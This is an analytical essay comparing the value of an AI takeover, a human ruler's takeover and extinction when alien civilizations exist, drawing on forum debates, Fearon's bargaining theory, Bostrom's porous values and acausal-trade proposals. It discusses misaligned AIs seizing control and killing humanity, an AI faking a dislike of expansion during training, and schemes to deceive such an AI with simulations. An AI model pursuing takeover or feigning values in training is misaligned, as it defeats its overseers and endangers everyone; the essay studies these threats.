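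Aliens can change the ranking only if an AI ruler and a human ruler would take different shares. Each extra unit Earth's ruler takes adds *v* and removes *s*·*a*, so expansion makes the universe better only if *v* is greater than *s*·*a*. With Riché's 0.84 for *s*, and 0.7 for *a* as the middle of the commenter's range for aliens, the threshold is about 0.59. An AI at 0.2, the middle of the range for AIs that take over, is well below that, so its expansion would make the universe worse.

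This example uses three more numbers, all invented. Suppose the AI takes all the space it can (*e* = 1) and creates a total value of 0.20, while the human ruler takes half the space and uses it at a value of 0.4. The ruler also creates 0.20, but aliens use most of the other half and add 0.29, for a total of 0.49. If humanity goes extinct and leaves no AI to expand, aliens settle 84% of the space at a value of 0.7, for a total of 0.59. If there are no aliens, *s* is zero, the ruler and the AI tie at 0.20, and extinction is worth nothing.

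The table repeats the sum for other values of *s*. Someone who relies on Finnveden's model would use 0.64. The value 0.5 is Riché's rough upper limit for a causal decision theorist who uses Cook's estimates of how common civilizations are.

| Outcome | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.64 | *s* = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover (*e* = 1, *v* = 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Human takeover (*e* = 0.5, *v* = 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
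| Extinction (*e* = 0) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

With these figures, extinction is a better outcome than the AI once *s* exceeds about 0.29, and a better outcome than the ruler once *s* exceeds about 0.57. One forum reader similarly concluded from Riché's assumptions that if aliens would soon claim the same resources and do as much good with them as we would have, an AI that fills space with something valueless is much worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone.

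The sum counts only what happens in space, so it leaves out the deaths of everyone alive and the end of everything people have built. Anyone who gives those losses special weight will not rank extinction first. The table also compares extinction only with futures in which somebody has already taken over. Extinction would rule out a future in which people keep control and use space well, which is worth 1 on this scale. The table therefore gives no reason to welcome a catastrophe while that future is still possible.

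The figure for aliens matters as much as the figure for *s*. If the sceptic in the forum exchange is right and aliens would do no better than a misaligned AI, *a* falls to about 0.2. With *s* at 0.84, extinction is worth 0.17, the AI 0.20 and the ruler 0.28, so extinction drops from first place to last. Aliens may also lose control of their own AIs. The 2022 comparison included a wild guess that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves this way. If the 0.7 holds only for aliens who stay in control, and alien AIs settle the other third of the space with a value of 0.2, *a* is about 0.53. Extinction is then worth 0.45 and the ruler 0.42, which is too close for the order to mean much.

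A human takeover can also be better because it leaves more space to others, even if the human ruler uses his share less well than an AI would. Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI would make better use of the future than a human ruler. If the AI's *v* is 0.4 and the ruler's is 0.3, and the AI still takes everything while the ruler takes half, the AI's total is 0.40 and the ruler's is 0.44. Human takeover is then slightly better, and AI takeover would be better only if the AI's *v* exceeded 0.44.

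The value per unit can also be negative. MacAskill pointed out in the same exchange that a misaligned AI that promotes suffering is much worse than one that promotes something valueless. The same is true of a sadistic dictator, and each galaxy that either reached would make things worse. People who care far more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness might also assign a negative value to alien expansion, since, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz note, spreading sentient beings through space multiplies the amount of suffering even if most lives go well. On that view, a paperclip maximizer that felt nothing and kept sentient aliens out of a million galaxies would do some good.

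The calculation also simplifies by using one value of *s* for all the space left over, although aliens would reach the galaxies nearest Earth last. A ruler who took the nearest half would leave the half that aliens were most likely to settle, so he would displace fewer aliens than the example implies. It counts only aliens who would have arrived later, and leaves out harm to any already living in the space taken.

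### Would a human ruler take less space?

Nobody has estimated how much of the universe a human ruler would take, and the example's result depends heavily on the assumption that the ruler takes half. The LessWrong user who thought power-seekers care little about other galaxies would presumably assume a much smaller share, and the critic who expected even a selfish ruler to send out probes would assume a larger one.

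A comment under Davidson's note bears on this disagreement, although it was about how dictators treat people. The commenter described a common model in which the benefit people get from wealth grows with its logarithm. On that model, going from one galaxy to ten is worth as much to the ruler as going from a billion galaxies to ten billion. Extra wealth matters less and less but never stops mattering. If probes copy themselves and the first few take almost no resources to build, a ruler with such preferences would still launch them. He might refuse if he saw some danger in it, such as distant colonies growing into rivals he couldn't supervise.

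A repressive regime might also fail to expand without ever deciding not to. In the 2022 comparison, an alignment researcher thought that humans without superintelligence would do well in space as long as groups could always break away and try new ways of living. Without that freedom, the researcher saw a big chance that civilization would get stuck in a bad state and never make much use of the stars. A human ruler with powerful AI would have far better technology than the people in that scenario, but the same reason to stop anyone from leaving.

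If a ruler has local values, the total depends mostly on whether he ignores distant galaxies or hoards them. Suppose he cares only about the nearest tenth of the space and uses it at 0.4. If he ignores the rest, his own territory contributes 0.04 and aliens contribute 0.53, for a total of 0.57. If he sends probes to seize everything and keeps the other nine tenths as fuel he never uses, the total is 0.04. His values are the same in both cases, and how well he uses his own tenth hardly affects the total. The LessWrong user and the critic who expected probes disagreed about whether such a ruler would seize distant galaxies, and the answer could change a human takeover from slightly worse than extinction to much worse than the AI takeover in the example.

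The AI might not take everything either. In his own simple model, Riché assumed that a misaligned AI founds a space-faring civilization only half the time. He argued that destroying humanity is easier for an AI that doesn't need to survive the attempt, and that conflicts between AIs might happen too fast for either side to think well. He added that developers may train AIs to keep their impact low, to care little about the distant future and not to put their own survival first. An AI that destroys itself along with humanity has not taken over, so that case belongs under extinction. The effect of training is more relevant, though an AI that has taken over has plainly not learned to keep its impact low. More resources help with almost any long-term goal, so I expect most AIs that take over to expand unless their values specifically hold them back.

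### Training AIs not to expand

Most AI safety work tries to raise the chance that Earth founds a space-faring civilization whose AI is aligned. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* argues that if aliens would settle the space anyway, the better aim is to make sure that any civilization Earth does found is aligned, and that preventing a misaligned AI from colonizing space serves this aim as well as aligning it does. Riché's series calls this kind of work "Plan B". Its main example is training early AIs to actively want not to colonize space, because they might otherwise develop a drive to expand as a means to other ends. If the AIs turn out to be corrigible, the developers can remove this preference later. If alignment fails, the AI that takes over does not expand into space.

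In the worked example, an AI takeover in which the AI never left Earth would be worth 0.59, the same as extinction. That is almost three times the value of the AI taking everything, and more than the human ruler's 0.49. So if the training worked, AI takeover would become better than human takeover, at least for someone who accepts those numbers.

Riché compared a fixed amount of effort on this proposal, Plan B, with the same effort on making any civilization from Earth more likely to be aligned. The model gives a misaligned civilization no value and values alien space at 75% of what a civilization from Earth would achieve on average. It also assumes that probabilities close to 0 or 1 are harder to shift than middling ones. With a 50% chance that alignment succeeds, effort on Plan B did 56% as much good as effort on alignment. With a 1% chance, it did only 19% as much. Plan B compares worse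 when alignment is likely to fail because the model bases the value of alien civilizations on Earth's average, so a lower chance of alignment here also reduces the expected value of leaving them the space. Someone who thinks humans are unusually bad at alignment would reject that link and rate Plan B higher than Riché does. If nobody else would use the space, the model gives Plan B no value.

The proposal depends on one part of training succeeding when the rest has failed. Riché thinks this should not be extremely hard as long as developers have some control over what AIs value. Davidson thinks a takeover is strong evidence against corrigibility but weaker evidence about other values. If so, an AI that had stopped obeying people could still dislike expansion. But if, as some commenters expect, a capable AI would behave well in training whatever its real goals, it could fake a dislike of space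 travel too.

Even a perfectly reliable preference against expansion would be a gamble on aliens being there. If *s* is zero, an AI that uses space at 0.2 creates 0.20 by taking everything and nothing in space by staying at home, so the training would have destroyed the only value left. If aliens use space at 0.7, keeping the AI at home is better only if they would settle more than about 29% of what it leaves. On Finnveden's estimates, a causal decision theorist should expect them to settle at most about 1%, and so should let the AI expand, provided it would do some good in space. An AI that would spread suffering is better kept at home whether or not aliens are there.

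## Encounters with aliens under a misaligned AI and under a human ruler

The calculations above count aliens only as latecomers who would have taken the galaxies if Earth's ruler had not. Ships from Earth may also reach places where aliens already live. Buhler (2023), in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, asked whether a superintelligence from Earth and one from an alien civilization would cooperate or fight if they met. He thinks the answer depends heavily on what the aliens value. For instance, if they care more about suffering than Earth's AI does, a conflict that causes a great deal of suffering becomes less likely. As far as he knew, nobody was trying to predict alien values, although he thought doing so was no harder than modelling how aliens spread.

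A commenter replied that the question has no practical importance unless we already live inside an alien sphere of influence, since a superintelligence from Earth would predict alien values much better than we can. That is a good reason to leave the diplomacy until later, but a takeover determines who will use those predictions and for what purpose. Someone else asked Buhler whether an AI with more matter could always overpower one with less, and he didn't know. If it could, few encounters would be between equals, and most aliens would depend on the stronger side's goodwill.

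### Life that cannot bargain

Weaker life may be much more common than civilizations as powerful as the one that encounters it. In Cook's best-fitting world, for each civilization like ours that expands, about 39 never do, though many of those would have died out before anyone reached them. Biospheres that never produced a civilization should be more common still, because some of the hard steps toward civilization probably come after life begins.

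A forest or a society without industry can't retaliate against an interstellar power that harms it, so its fate depends on whether that power cares about it. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* lists what could happen to humans if aliens came here, and the same harms could occur if the invaders came from Earth. Many of these harms require no ill will. The invaders might take a planet apart for energy, bring diseases or wreck a habitat while extracting resources. Others require a motive, such as wanting the inhabitants for labour or experiments, or enjoying torturing them.

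An AI that didn't care about aliens would still harm them in ways that require no ill will. It would have hardly any use for their labour, given what its machines could do. A galaxy like ours has about 100 billion stars, so leaving one inhabited system alone would mean giving up only about one part in 100 billion of a galaxy. An AI with even a faint concern for living things would accept that loss, but one with no concern at all would take the planet for the tiny gain. If some kindness survives from training, as Davidson expects, a trace of it might be enough to protect weak aliens, but if his critics are right, we can't count on even that.

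A misaligned AI might spare some aliens out of self-interest. If it expects to meet civilizations as powerful as itself, it could study an unusual biosphere to learn what evolved minds tend to be like, though it could also record what it needed and then destroy the biosphere. *Game theory effect of potential alien civilizations on AI* suggests that the possibility of alien rivals gives an AI a reason to keep biological minds around, because their abilities may complement its own. The paper acknowledges that this reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that pursues something arbitrary, such as paperclips, without weighing its own survival.

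History gives little support to the common expectation that a human ruler would treat weak aliens better than a misaligned AI would. European settlers in the Americas and Australia took land from people they could talk to, and their diseases killed many whom they never met. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes DiGiovanni's point that factory farming has grown exponentially. Most people who eat farmed animals wish them no harm, but they want cheap meat and the animals can't retaliate. These motives would be much weaker for a ruler with advanced technology, who could make meat without animals and wouldn't need anybody's land to live on. Powerful groups have also shown restraint when it required little sacrifice. India, for example, bars outsiders from North Sentinel Island, whose people refuse contact.

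Restraint of this kind often came after campaigners and voters demanded it, and a ruler who has seized the world can ignore both, so he would probably treat aliens worse than humanity's record suggests. Still, nearly all people have some sympathy for living creatures, and sparing weak aliens would take few resources. A human ruler therefore seems more likely than a misaligned AI to spare them, but also more likely to keep some of them for amusement or cruelty. Whether the ruler or the AI would be worse depends on how one weighs a destroyed biosphere against a tormented one. Someone who thinks that most wild animals have bad lives may not much regret the destruction.

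### Why equals usually prefer a bargain

Civilizations of similar strength can fight, divide territory or combine their goals. States face a similar choice, and the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why rational governments ever fight. In his example, two states dispute $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each on average. Both do better under any split that gives each more than $30, such as $40 and $60. Such splits exist because war destroys $40 that a deal would save.

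More generally, suppose sides A and B dispute a stake worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A accepts any share above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B accepts any deal that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The range of deals both sides would accept is therefore as wide as the total cost of the war, *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. If B is so weak that A is certain to win, *p* is 1 and B can demand at most *c*<sub>A</sub>, the damage it can do to A. A society without spaceflight can do practically no damage, so it can demand practically nothing.

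Between equally matched civilizations, distance probably makes war harder for an attacker. In Foresight Institute's *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, Anders Sandberg discusses how the speed of light limits conquest, diplomacy and trade. Sandberg has given the example of a missile fired at somebody on Mars, which takes months to arrive, so the target has time to move out of the way. In Earth orbit, where everything is close, lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. A civilization spread over thousands of galaxies should be very hard to destroy.

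Some weapons might be exceptions. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* warns that there may be no conceivable defence against vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at close to lightspeed and destroy everything it reached. Such a weapon would be useless for conquest but might be useful for blackmail. Physicists can't yet rule out vacuum decay, and one forum writer puts the probability that dangers like this are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day".

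If neither side can win without using a lot of resources, they could keep the border where their expansions met. They could also make what Buhler and others call a values handshake, in which two AIs agree to pursue a mixture of both sets of goals, weighted by each side's strength. They would then not have to spend resources guarding the border, and they might be able to use some galaxies for both sets of goals at once.

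### How bargaining breaks down

Fearon's argument makes wars harder to explain, and one of his explanations is private information. If each side in the $100 dispute is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no split satisfies both. Rational sides with the same information should agree on the odds, so the disagreement has to come from something only one of them knows. They can't resolve it by talking, because each gains from bluffing. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff rated his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence on Russia's weak points and knew how much its own army had improved. If Japan had announced this, Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. Two civilizations at first contact would know even less about each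 other and would have no record of each other's past wars.

Deals also fail when a side can't bind itself to keep them. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. States face the same problem when attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war, as a share of what is at stake. This danger seems smaller between civilizations spread too widely for one attack to destroy them.

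Shifts in power are probably a bigger danger. Suppose a declining side values permanent control of all the disputed territory at 100 and would lose 20 by fighting, whether or not it won. Today it would win with a probability of 70%, so fighting is worth 50 to it. Later its probability of winning would be only 30%, so fighting would be worth 10, and its rival would offer it no more than about that. The rising side would promise more now to avoid a war, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger. Unless immediate concessions can make up the difference, the declining side attacks, even though both sides would have preferred a binding promise of 60. A young civilization that could still expand into empty galaxies would be the rising side when it met a neighbour already surrounded by others.

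Territory can cause the same problem when holding it makes a side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. This led to a war that, in Fearon's view, both sides clearly wanted to avoid.

Fearon is less convinced that rational sides fight because they can't divide what they are fighting over. Two princes can't each have half a throne, but one can accept payment to withdraw, and they could in principle draw lots. Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) concluded that indivisible stakes are another commitment problem. A lottery could settle the dispute without the destruction of a war, if the loser would accept the result.

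The bargaining argument doesn't cover a side that enjoys the fight. Fearon sets this case aside, but his example can be extended to it. Two leaders are dividing $100, and each expects $50 from a war that would cost him $20, so each needs more than $30 to prefer a deal. If one were spiteful enough to value the fighting itself at $45, war would be worth 50 − 20 + 45 = $75 to him. No split of $100 would then satisfy both, and they would go to war. If he valued the fighting at only $30, a deal would still be possible, but he would need more than $60 instead of more than $30.

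This assumes that the aliens are rational too. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) argues that assumptions about rational, expansionist aliens need better grounding.

### Which ruler would be the better neighbour

Hanson and colleagues estimate that the first meeting between equals is at least 200 million years away. A human ruler's temper would matter then only if he were still alive or had built his wishes into the AIs acting for him. AIs would presumably handle the meeting after either takeover, so the two cases would differ in whose goals the AIs served.

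Concern for others matters less between equals than it does for weak aliens, because equals can defend themselves, but it still affects what a conflict looks like. Riché lists, without endorsing it, the argument that a civilization from Earth might cause more suffering than others because conflicts may target its values. An enemy could blackmail a ruler who cared about conscious beings by threatening to make them suffer, whereas it would threaten a paperclip maximizer by melting paperclips. An indifferent AI wouldn't rule out threats of suffering entirely, since it would have no scruples about making them against aliens who did care.

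A human ruler looks clearly worse than a misaligned AI on spite, since the "dark triad" personalities whom Davidson expects to seize power might enjoy humiliating a rival. An AI would probably want to do this only if its training rewarded it for beating opponents and it came to value their losing as well as its own winning.

An AI may be less generous than a human ruler in dividing territory with aliens. A paperclip maximizer can use every galaxy and would never leave one to them out of kindness. It could still bargain, because it cares only about the number of paperclips. Half the galaxies for certain are worth as much to it as an even chance of getting them all, and a deal avoids the losses of a war. But it would attack whenever it could win with few losses, so its neighbours would be safe only as long as they stayed strong.

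A human ruler's satisfaction might rise more slowly than his territory does. If it rose with the square root of his territory, he would prefer any guaranteed share above 25 galaxies to an even chance of 100 or nothing, even if war did no damage. But the argument that rivals can find a settlement both prefer to war fails for leaders who love a gamble, and Fearon, who makes that argument, names Hitler as a possible case. Anyone who has seized the whole world may well have taken an enormous gamble to do it. Some human aims are also harder to reconcile with having neighbours than making paperclips is. A ruler who wants every mind in the universe to share his faith can't be satisfied with half of them, and an AI that can't tolerate any other powerful agent would be just as hard to deal with.

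Any ruler would find it difficult to keep promises at these distances. If a civilization expanded at half of lightspeed for 200 million years, its border would be 100 million light years from Earth, and a question sent from there to the capital would take 200 million years to be answered. Whoever guards the border would therefore have to uphold a treaty without consulting the capital. An AI could write the terms into its own copies, and might let the aliens inspect the code. A human can't open his mind to inspection, but he could hand the border to AIs he had built to honour the treaty, if he were willing to give up the power to break it. Neither ruler would start with a good reputation, since the AI would have betrayed its makers and the human would have betrayed everybody else.

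The AI would be better than a human ruler at avoiding wars by mistake, because it is more competent. Fearon suspects that leaders' limited ability to cope with a complicated world may cause more disagreement about relative strength than secret information does. He knew of no clear case in which a government saw its opponent stand firm and concluded that its own chances of winning were lower. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon discusses, also blamed leaders' tendency to surround themselves with yes-men. A dictator could train his AIs to flatter him too, so having AI advisers wouldn't necessarily close the gap. Between equally strong civilizations, I would still guess that the AI is the safer neighbour, mainly because it lacks spite, though its readiness to attack anyone who weakens takes away much of that advantage.

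### Goals that leave room for others

Some goals would make a power much easier to live with, whoever holds them. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom 2014) calls a value porous if it concerns a very large region but takes few resources to satisfy in any one place. Its example is an AI that wants at least one "cookie" in every Hubble volume, a region about as large as the universe we can observe. A cookie is some small object that is easy to make, such as a particular one-megabyte file. The AI can't put cookies in regions it will never reach, but the AIs living there can, using almost no resources, so they could offer cookies in return for influence over what it does in its own region.

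Bostrom designed porous goals, which others can satisfy with few resources, for acausal trade. They would also help where two civilizations meet, since a neighbour could keep all its galaxies and satisfy such a goal by putting a cookie in each. A paperclip maximizer's goal is the opposite of porous, because every paperclip takes up matter that somebody else might want.

He proposed porous values as a fallback for developers who can't yet specify a good goal. They would combine the main goal, *U*<sub>1</sub>, with a porous one, *U*<sub>2</sub>, which runs from 0 to 1. Leaving out a tiny extra term, and assuming *U*<sub>1</sub> isn't negative, the AI would maximize

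*U*<sub>1</sub> × (1 + *γ* × *U*<sub>2</sub>),

where *γ* sets how much the porous goal counts. Suppose the main goal goes wrong and the AI ends up wanting paperclips. Without the porous part, Bostrom thinks, it might have no interest in acausal trade, perhaps because it values only the paperclips it makes itself. With it, the AI still has something to gain from pleasing others.

In Bostrom's example, the AI controls 10^11 galaxies, *γ* is 0.1 and *U*<sub>2</sub> is the fraction of alien AIs that build a cookie. He calculates that the AI would give up as many as 10^9 galaxies to get 1% of the alien AIs to build one, but his formula gives 10^8. Raising *U*<sub>2</sub> from 0 to 0.01 raises the bracketed term from 1 to 1.001, which is worth about a thousandth of the galaxies. He then assumes that the aliens capture 1% of the gains from trade, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values,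 and that these values carry 1% of the weight in their decisions. That leaves humans 1,000 galaxies on his figure and 100 on the corrected one. Either would be a great deal for people who would otherwise get nothing.

The scheme requires a cookie that another superintelligence can guess but that a civilization at our level won't stumble on. It also matters how cookies are counted. If *U*<sub>2</sub> were the fraction of all Hubble volumes with a cookie, and only one volume in 10^200 contained a superintelligence, nothing anyone did could change *U*<sub>2</sub> noticeably.

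An AI is unlikely to acquire a value like this by accident, so its developers would have to instill it deliberately, and it would have to survive whatever corrupted the AI's main goal. Human rulers may already have porous wishes. A vain ruler might want a monument to himself in every galaxy, which neighbouring civilizations could build with very few resources. A wish that nobody anywhere be tortured would also take few resources to satisfy, unless those civilizations value torture.

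### Vinding's argument and its critics

The writer Magnus Vinding argued in a 2024 essay, which Riché quotes, that a large part of our impact may come through our effects on civilizations beyond Earth. He thinks this matters most for decisions that could lock in values for a very long time, as a lasting takeover would. Humanity seems to have appeared early, so powerful neighbours may arise later even if none exist now. Vinding also considers the possibility that a quiet alien power has already spread here. It would be much stronger than we are, but even a slight influence on it could matter a great deal because of its reach.

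He expects AI safety work that aims only at human survival, or only at reducing human suffering, to neglect all this. He suspects this is partly because distant events feel less important than they are. He answers the objection that the subject is too speculative by saying that at least one of the possible routes of influence doesn't seem extremely unlikely. He treats doubts about whether we can do anything useful as a reason for more research. He therefore offers little practical advice beyond studying how to design AIs for such encounters and staying humble.

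A commenter agreed that we will inevitably affect aliens, but doubted that we can tell whether our influence makes things better or worse, and didn't expect to find evidence strong enough to settle it. Vinding accepted that our best estimate may stay close to fifty-fifty, but thought it would be a striking coincidence if it were exactly that. Vinding argued that if the considerations we know of favor one answer, and the ones we don't know of are unrelated to them, we should still favor that answer. One reply was that a person can hold an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities such as 30% to 70%, without claiming that anything balances exactly. Vinding answered that complete agnosticism in any form would be a coincidence for someone who had thought a choice through, though less of one when the options were much alike.

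Vinding's reply helps only if the known considerations clearly favour one takeover over the other, and they don't. Weak aliens would probably be safer encountering a human ruler, while strong aliens may be safer encountering a misaligned AI. Weak aliens are probably far more numerous, but strong ones hold nearly all the territory, and nobody has estimated how much value is at stake in each kind of encounter.

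## Acausal trade with civilizations that can never be reached

Acausal trade would let Earth's ruler bargain with civilizations that no ship or signal will ever reach, though neither side would find out whether the other had done its part. Each side must be able to work out how the other would act, but the two need not be similar, as they must be for evidential cooperation.

### The steps of a trade

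Suppose an AI that has taken over Earth wants paperclips, and a civilization beyond its reach wants gardens. The AI must first estimate how likely such a civilization is to exist. It has no direct evidence, so it reasons from the size of the universe and the kinds of mind that evolution and engineering tend to produce. LessWrong's reference article *acausal trade* describes agents that scale the favours they do for each possible partner to the probability that the partner exists. No trade starts if the universe is small, or if the AI's goal is so peculiar that nobody far away would think to cater for it.

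The AI must also know what the civilization wants, precisely enough to make some of it here. An AI out of reach can't advance some goals. Stuart Armstrong's series *Acausal trade* (2017) describes an agent that wants the largest possible network in which every node knows the name of every other. Building a second network out of reach doesn't help, because its nodes would never learn the names in the first. The civilization must also care about what happens in places it can never reach. Such concern isn't unusual, since people already grieve over the sufferings of the long dead.

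The AI then has to predict the civilization's policy. It should plant gardens only if the civilization makes paperclips for agents who plant gardens and not for agents who don't. If the civilization makes paperclips for everybody, or for nobody, the AI has no reason to plant gardens. The civilization has to make the same judgement about an AI it can't observe. One side may be unable to predict the other, or may have resolved never to trade in this way. They may also disagree about how much each should do for the other. In the simplest model in *Acausal trade*, each agent is in a separate room, and a deal is fair if both gain equally. Armstrong sets aside how to compare the gains of agents with very different goals, which real traders would have to settle without communicating.

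Finally, the AI plants the gardens. No court will punish it for keeping the land, so it might plan to back out at the last moment. The usual answer is that a good enough predictor foresees this plan and never makes the paperclips. This answer persuades only an agent that thinks its choice bears on what a distant predictor has concluded about it, so a causal decision theorist would keep the land.

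Let *q* be the amount by which planting gardens raises the probability that the civilization makes paperclips. It combines all of these doubts and plays the same role as acausal influence did in the money game. If the AI gives up value *c* to plant the gardens and would gain value *b* from the paperclips, it should plant them when *q* × *b* is greater than *c*.

### An exchange of one percent

Take two civilizations with equally large territories. Each wants something of its own in both territories, and its satisfaction with a territory is the square root of the share that serves its wishes there. Without trade, each uses all of its own territory for itself and gets nothing from the other's, so its total is √1 + √0 = 1. If each instead devotes 1% of its territory to the other's wishes, the total for each is

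√0.99 + √0.01 ≈ 0.995 + 0.1 = 1.095.

Each civilization gives up about 0.005 and receives 0.1, because it gives up the galaxies that matter least to it and receives the first few in a territory that previously held nothing it wanted.

The benefit is about 20 times the loss, so the exchange is worthwhile whenever *q* is above roughly 0.05. Doubt still shrinks the deal, because each side gives less and each gift is less likely to make a difference. With these square roots, the best share to give is *q*² / (1 + *q*²). If *q* is 0.1, that is about 1%, and the expected gain is half a percent. If *q* is 0.01, the best share is one part in ten thousand.

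In the example, a civilization's satisfaction levels off separately within each territory. A civilization whose satisfaction levels off with the total amount in the whole universe would gain much less, because a very large universe may already contain plenty of what it likes.

A civilization that values every galaxy equally gains nothing from the exchange, because its total is still 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, and any doubt about the partner makes the deal a loss. With perfect prediction, the square-root civilization would give up 1% of its territory for about one part in 40,000 of the other's, while the civilization that values every galaxy equally would want at least 1%, about 400 times as much. If its *q* were only 0.1, it would want at least 10%.

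Such a maximizer can still trade with a civilization that values each extra galaxy less than the last. If the square-root civilization gives the maximizer 10% of its galaxies and gets 1% of the maximizer's in return, the totals are about 1.05 for the square-root civilization and 1.09 for the maximizer, compared with 1 each without trade. Two maximizers can trade if they own different things. In a toy example on LessWrong, one agent mostly needs time and the other mostly needs space. If the first is in a world with plenty of space and little time, it can do more good by pursuing the other's goal there, provided the other would do the same for it.

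Two maximizers may also both value some third thing. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, people who spend their resources on simulations of themselves each get a utility of 1, but if they all agree to fund something everyone values, each gets 1,000. Forethought thinks other kinds of moral trade work less well when everybody's preferences are linear, meaning that each extra galaxy is worth as much as the last. A paperclip maximizer could join an agreement to fund a shared good only if it and its partners valued some of the same things.

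A human ruler who wants only comfort would give up a distant galaxy for very little, but a faraway civilization has nothing to offer him because he cares only about what happens near him. He becomes a good trading partner if he also cares about something wherever it happens, such as wanting nobody anywhere to be tortured, because he would give up galaxies he hardly wants in return for less torture elsewhere. A maximizing AI that values paperclips wherever they are could trade with any civilization that has spare matter, but it would give up a galaxy only for at least as many paperclips as it could have made there.

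### Paying an AI to spare humans

Most of the argument about acausal trade after an AI takeover concerns one small trade, in which the AI lets people on Earth survive. An AI that didn't care about humans would probably kill them as a side effect of industry, for example by boiling the oceans. Civilizations elsewhere might offer it something in return for sparing them, and the most likely to do so are human civilizations that avoided an AI takeover.

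*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (David Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a way to get an unaligned AI to spare humanity that also works on AIs with little interest in acausal reasoning. If humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles much of space, it should spend a small part of its resources simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations should be good enough to fool an AI that has just become able to take over the world. The simulators watch what the AI does after its takeover. To pass, it must prevent other dangerous AIs, otherwise leave people alone, and rewrite itself so that it can never harm them, all before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails gets at best a computer to run on.

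An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether its world is real or one of these simulations. If it wants paperclips, sparing humanity loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is simulated. Sparing people is therefore worthwhile if the probability of being in a simulation is above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi thinks a young AI would easily assign a probability that high, since successful civilizations could run many simulations for every real takeover.

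The commenter Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that the AI could do the same thing. After wiping out humanity, it could simulate young AIs that are rewarded for doing as they please. The less chance humans ever had of winning, the fewer simulations it would need to cancel out the humans' simulations. Bushnaq also doubted that a sensible paperclip maximizer would care about the number of copies. He thought it would consider how likely humans were to end up with the universe instead of an AI, and how much they would offer in trade if they did.

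If humans win with probability *p* and would then give the AI *P* planets, sparing Earth is worthwhile for such an AI when *p* × *P* is greater than 1 − *p*. If *p* is 10%, humans have to give more than nine planets. If it is one in a million, they have to give about a million, which is still a tiny fraction of a galaxy. Matolcsi accepted that simulations add nothing for an AI that reasons like this. He kept them because the first AI to take over might be a causal decision theorist, as he thinks many people are, and would then spare Earth only if it believed that it might personally receive the ten planets.

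### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that decision theory would not rescue people from a misaligned AI. A paperclip maximizer cooperates only when doing so yields more paperclips, not because it likes agents who reason as it does. He also rejected schemes in which humans ask the AI for half the universe and promise to use part of that half to reward simulated copies of it. If the AI agreed and got back 1% of the universe, it would end up with 51%, when it could have kept everything. Matolcsi's scheme avoids this objection because the payment comes from worlds in which humans won outright, and the scheme asks for one planet and offers ten.

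Soares doubted that those worlds had enough resources to do it. His argument used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which reality splits into branches whenever a quantum event could go more than one way. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance may just not know which outcome the facts already favour, so their estimate doesn't mean that humanity survives in 20% of branches. If our world needed 75 coin tosses to all go its way, only one branch in 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22, would survive. He estimated that the survivors in such a branch could give up everything they owned and barely buy one star for the rest.

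Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought this number far too pessimistic. Small accidents over a few decades change which children people have and who falls ill at a bad moment, so other branches should contain somewhat luckier versions of the same effort. They argued that someone who thinks the odds are that fixed shouldn't expect his own work on AI safety to achieve anything. Soares answered that he might live in a world where his choices do matter, and that he should act for the sake of those worlds. He added that branches that split off from ours recently contain people who care about us in particular, but nearly all of them fail as we do. Older branches contain more survivors, but those survivors have vastly more failed populations to rescue.

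Soares had argued that survivors couldn't tell real failed civilizations from the far greater number of merely imaginable ones, and so would waste their simulations on AIs that never existed. He withdrew this argument while the two were working out the terms of a bet to settle the dispute. The survivors could, for example, look for a real species in their own territory that was about to launch a misaligned AI, and study that one.

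Soares still thought the simulation was unnecessary. Aliens who would secretly test an AI and reward it with two stars for giving up one could instead arrive openly and buy its creators for two stars. On this view, human survival depends on who the buyers are and what they want with us, and Soares expected the result to be weird rather than nice. Some buyers might keep people as curiosities. He conceded that buyers acting out of something like a contractual obligation would not be a vanishingly small share.

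Another weakness of Matolcsi's plan is that the AI has to predict that the winners will keep their side of the trade. One commenter advised him not to promise anything in advance, since acausal trade might be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands. Another, Wei Dai, thought a promise wouldn't work anyway, just as an adult will ignore his childhood oath to spend his fortune on comic books. Matolcsi himself worried that once he and his friends were safe, his future self might decide that ten planets were too much to give for one. He hoped he would still feel bound, but decided against a blanket commitment.

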